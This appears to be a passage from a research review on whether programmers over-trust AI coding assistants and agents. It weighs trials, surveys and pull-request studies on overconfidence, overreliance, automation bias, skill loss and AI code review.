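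Perry and colleagues at Stanford tested whether the two groups differed at all, while Sandoval and colleagues in New York tested whether the assisted group was more than 10% worse. If a large trial found a flaw rate that was reliably 5% higher with AI, the result would be positive on the first test and negative on the second. These two trials were too small to measure the difference that precisely, so some of the disagreement between them may be due to chance.

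## Later evidence on overreliance and automation bias

Researchers have followed up less on the Stanford team's finding about confidence than on its finding about code. Later authors still cite the Stanford result as proof that programmers rely too much on AI, which is a different claim. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers the risks of having AI write software from instructions in ordinary language, cites it under the heading "Overtrust and Automation Bias".

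### What a study has to measure

Overconfidence is believing that one's code is more secure than it is. To detect it, researchers have to ask programmers how secure they think their code is and then assess the code. To attribute it to AI, they also need a control group, because programmers misjudge code they wrote by hand too. If 70% of people wrongly call their code secure whether or not they use an assistant, the assistant hasn't made people more overconfident.

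Overreliance means accepting AI output that should have been checked, corrected or rejected. A high acceptance rate doesn't establish it, since accepting good code is sensible. Researchers need to know which suggestions were bad and how many of them people accepted. Someone can rely too much on AI without being overconfident, for instance if they are short of time and paste in a function they suspect is unsafe.

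Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own checking or over contrary evidence. A programmer who doesn't know about symbolic links and accepts a bad file check from an assistant is relying on it too much, but this may not be automation bias, because they might have accepted the same code from a colleague. A good test would give programmers the same flawed code, tell half of them that a machine wrote it, and compare how many flaws each half finds.

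By these standards, the Stanford study's control group provides evidence on overconfidence, and its recordings that link flaws to the assistant provide evidence on overreliance. The study didn't test for automation bias.

### Professional developers and false confidence

The closest later check on the confidence result is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026). They recruited 44 professional developers through the website Freelancer. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. They had two hours for both tasks and could use the web. The team varied the order and which task was done with Copilot, so 22 people did each task in each condition. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The participants knew that the researchers would judge their code on security.

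One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The other was to have an application count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, a system that lets people give software access to an account without handing over their password.

Copilot helped people produce working code. Everyone completed the TLS task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 91% of people produced a working solution with Copilot, compared with 45% without it.

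Security didn't improve in the same way, and no solution in either condition was fully secure. In the TLS task, nobody's code checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the intended server. Without this check, an attacker who intercepts the connection can present a certificate for a different server, and the program will accept it. In the OAuth task, everyone left out the "state" value, which lets a program confirm that a reply belongs to a request it made.

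These failures make the trial a poor test of whether Copilot changes the share of secure solutions but a useful test of confidence, because anyone who called a working solution secure was wrong. The Stanford comparison on encryption depended on two or three control participants who gave insecure answers, while this one has 22 people in each group.

| Task and condition | Thought it insecure | Neutral | Thought it secure |
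|---|---|---|---|
| TLS with Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| TLS without Copilot | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| OAuth with Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| OAuth without Copilot | 5 | 3 | 14 |

(The last two columns are own calculations from percentages in the paper.)

Fewer people recognised that their code was insecure when they had Copilot, as one would expect from the Stanford result. But the numbers are small, and Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.6 for TLS and 0.4 for OAuth (own calculation). The OAuth gap may also exist because 12 of the 22 people without Copilot didn't get a fully working program, which is a good reason to doubt that one has "solved this task securely".

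Responses at the other end of the scale don't support the Stanford claim. Across the two tasks, people thought their solution was secure 31 times out of 44 with Copilot and the same number without it.

The trial therefore supports the Stanford finding that people who use AI are often wrongly confident, but it neither confirms nor refutes that AI makes this more common. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, and its participants, tools and tasks all differed from Stanford's.

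### What a request for a security review repaired

Of the seven participants who mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, five had copied the wording from the task description and only two raised it deliberately. One of the two asked for a security review of a working OAuth solution, got sensible advice about storing credentials, and left the task without acting on it. This is hard to call overreliance, because the participant ignored good advice from the assistant.

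The other participant told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer to the TLS task accepted every certificate, which removes the protection against impostors. The answer included a note to replace that part before real use. When the participant asked Copilot to double-check, it fixed the problem.

Mousavi and colleagues then tried this more widely, adding a request to the 38 chats still available to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 solutions that used an outdated version of TLS or left the version open. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases and recommended one in 45% of the rest.

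It did much worse on OAuth. It warned against keeping secret keys in the code but couldn't remove keys the developers had already put there. For access tokens, which let a program into the user's account, it suggested hidden files or tighter file permissions, and the researchers judged both inadequate. It didn't flag the missing state value, a flaw in every solution, so a developer who relied on the review alone would have kept that flaw.

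### Distrust alongside everyday use

Surveys suggest that most programmers don't trust AI blindly. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), 84% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the output and 33% trusted it.

For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals and read 190 Reddit posts and comments. Most interviewees doubted that AI suggestions were secure, yet they used assistants for security-critical work such as finding vulnerabilities. They described reading the code, then running and fixing it, and about half also mentioned review by colleagues. Most checked mainly that the code worked, and one said they didn't check security at all.

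Many interviewees also worried that other developers would trust AI blindly. They may be right, or they may underestimate their own lapses. Interviews can't show which, and Klemmer and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have exaggerated how much they check AI output.

*Insecure by design?*, a later briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026), cites Klemmer and colleagues' interviews as showing that developers' ability to spot risks "did not match" their confidence. The interviews can't establish such overconfidence, because they covered what people said about checking and never tested their ability to spot risks.

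### How closely people review AI-written code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) came close to the ideal test for automation bias. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The same passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference should come from the label rather than the code.

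Participants spent longer looking at passages with the AI label, about 15 seconds (60%) longer for one 25-line passage. Many said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between points, which the team used to measure thoroughness, didn't change.

The extra viewing time counts against the idea that programmers accept AI code without checking it. But participants may have spent some of that time comparing the code with the prompt shown in the label, and the label's highlighting may also have drawn their attention. The main gap is that Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but chose not to score who found them, so we don't know whether participants caught more faults when they looked longer.

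Outside the laboratory, most evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can discuss before adopting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks with little supervision. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. More than a quarter of the human comments steered the agent rather than assessing its code. The paper notes, though, that maintainers may inspect a change without commenting.

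*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites two findings that seem to conflict. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, while Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI code than on human code. Both can be true if people skip many changes and spend longer on the ones they open. The extra rounds might also mean the code was worse.

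### Whether people keep the skill to check

Careful review only works if the reviewer understands the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using an AI assistant affects that understanding. They did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two short tasks with or without a GPT-4o assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the developers had used before. Both groups could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

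The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and wasn't significantly faster. The paper gives this as a 17% difference in scores, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The widest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors (a median of three, against one in the AI group) and had to work out what had gone wrong.

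Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked about it averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and because people chose their own approach, more capable or curious developers may have asked better questions.

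The experiment didn't measure security or whether anyone accepted bad code, so it isn't direct evidence of overreliance, but it does suggest how reliance could make later checking harder. A one-hour session can't show that programmers lose skills over a career, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

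### Reliance when agents write whole changes

The Stanford team measured reliance by counting copied answers, which was a rough measure even before coding agents. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who pasted AI code did about as well on the quiz as people who typed it by hand. Initial acceptance can also overstate reliance. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers eventually keep only 52% of AI suggestions.

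Users of a coding agent may have no code to copy, because the agent edits the files itself. They decide what to delegate, when to interrupt and whether to approve the result. Research has been slow to cover this way of working. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 user surveys from 2023 to 2025 and noted the lack of analysis of work with agents.

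For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up, and 50% sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers know they haven't checked properly, so their problem is closer to overreliance than to overconfidence.

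Agents also ask permission for actions such as running commands, reading files or connecting to outside services. Running a command can delete data and reading a file can expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, but the difference wasn't significant.

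Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, but it might still reflect other differences, such as the kind of work they do. The answers are also self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be reasonable.

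A better measure of overreliance on agents would compare the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss in agent-written changes with the share they miss in human-written ones. Researchers could also plant dangerous permission requests and measure how many reviewers miss. None of the studies above reports either measure, so the evidence that agents increase overreliance still comes mostly from developers' self-reports.

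### Whether AI reviewers can make up for weak human checking

Human checking might matter less if other AI systems catch the mistakes, and some evidence supports this. In Mousavi and colleagues' trial, a model that is now well behind the best repaired most of the outdated TLS settings after a single follow-up request. Self-review also helped the newer models in Kabanov's tests. These results show that AI review can remove flaws when somebody asks for it and applies the changes.

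Records from real projects are less encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analyses 3,109 pull requests and finds that projects merged 45% of those with only AI reviewers and 68% of those with only human reviewers. Much of the AI feedback was noise. But maintainers may leave the changes they care least about to the AI, which would lower the merge rate even if its reviews were good.

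Adoption rates are similarly hard to interpret. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. The AI's suggestions may have been worse, or developers may have ignored good ones, as one of Mousavi's participants did. Neither merge rates nor adoption rates measure how many vulnerabilities reach the finished program.

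People can also rely too much on an AI reviewer. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that models can misjudge whether code meets a requirement and still give plausible reasons. It describes an alternative in which developers must justify a decision before they can accept a suggestion. Shen and Tamkin's results give some reason to try this, since the participants who stopped to ask how the code worked understood it better afterwards.
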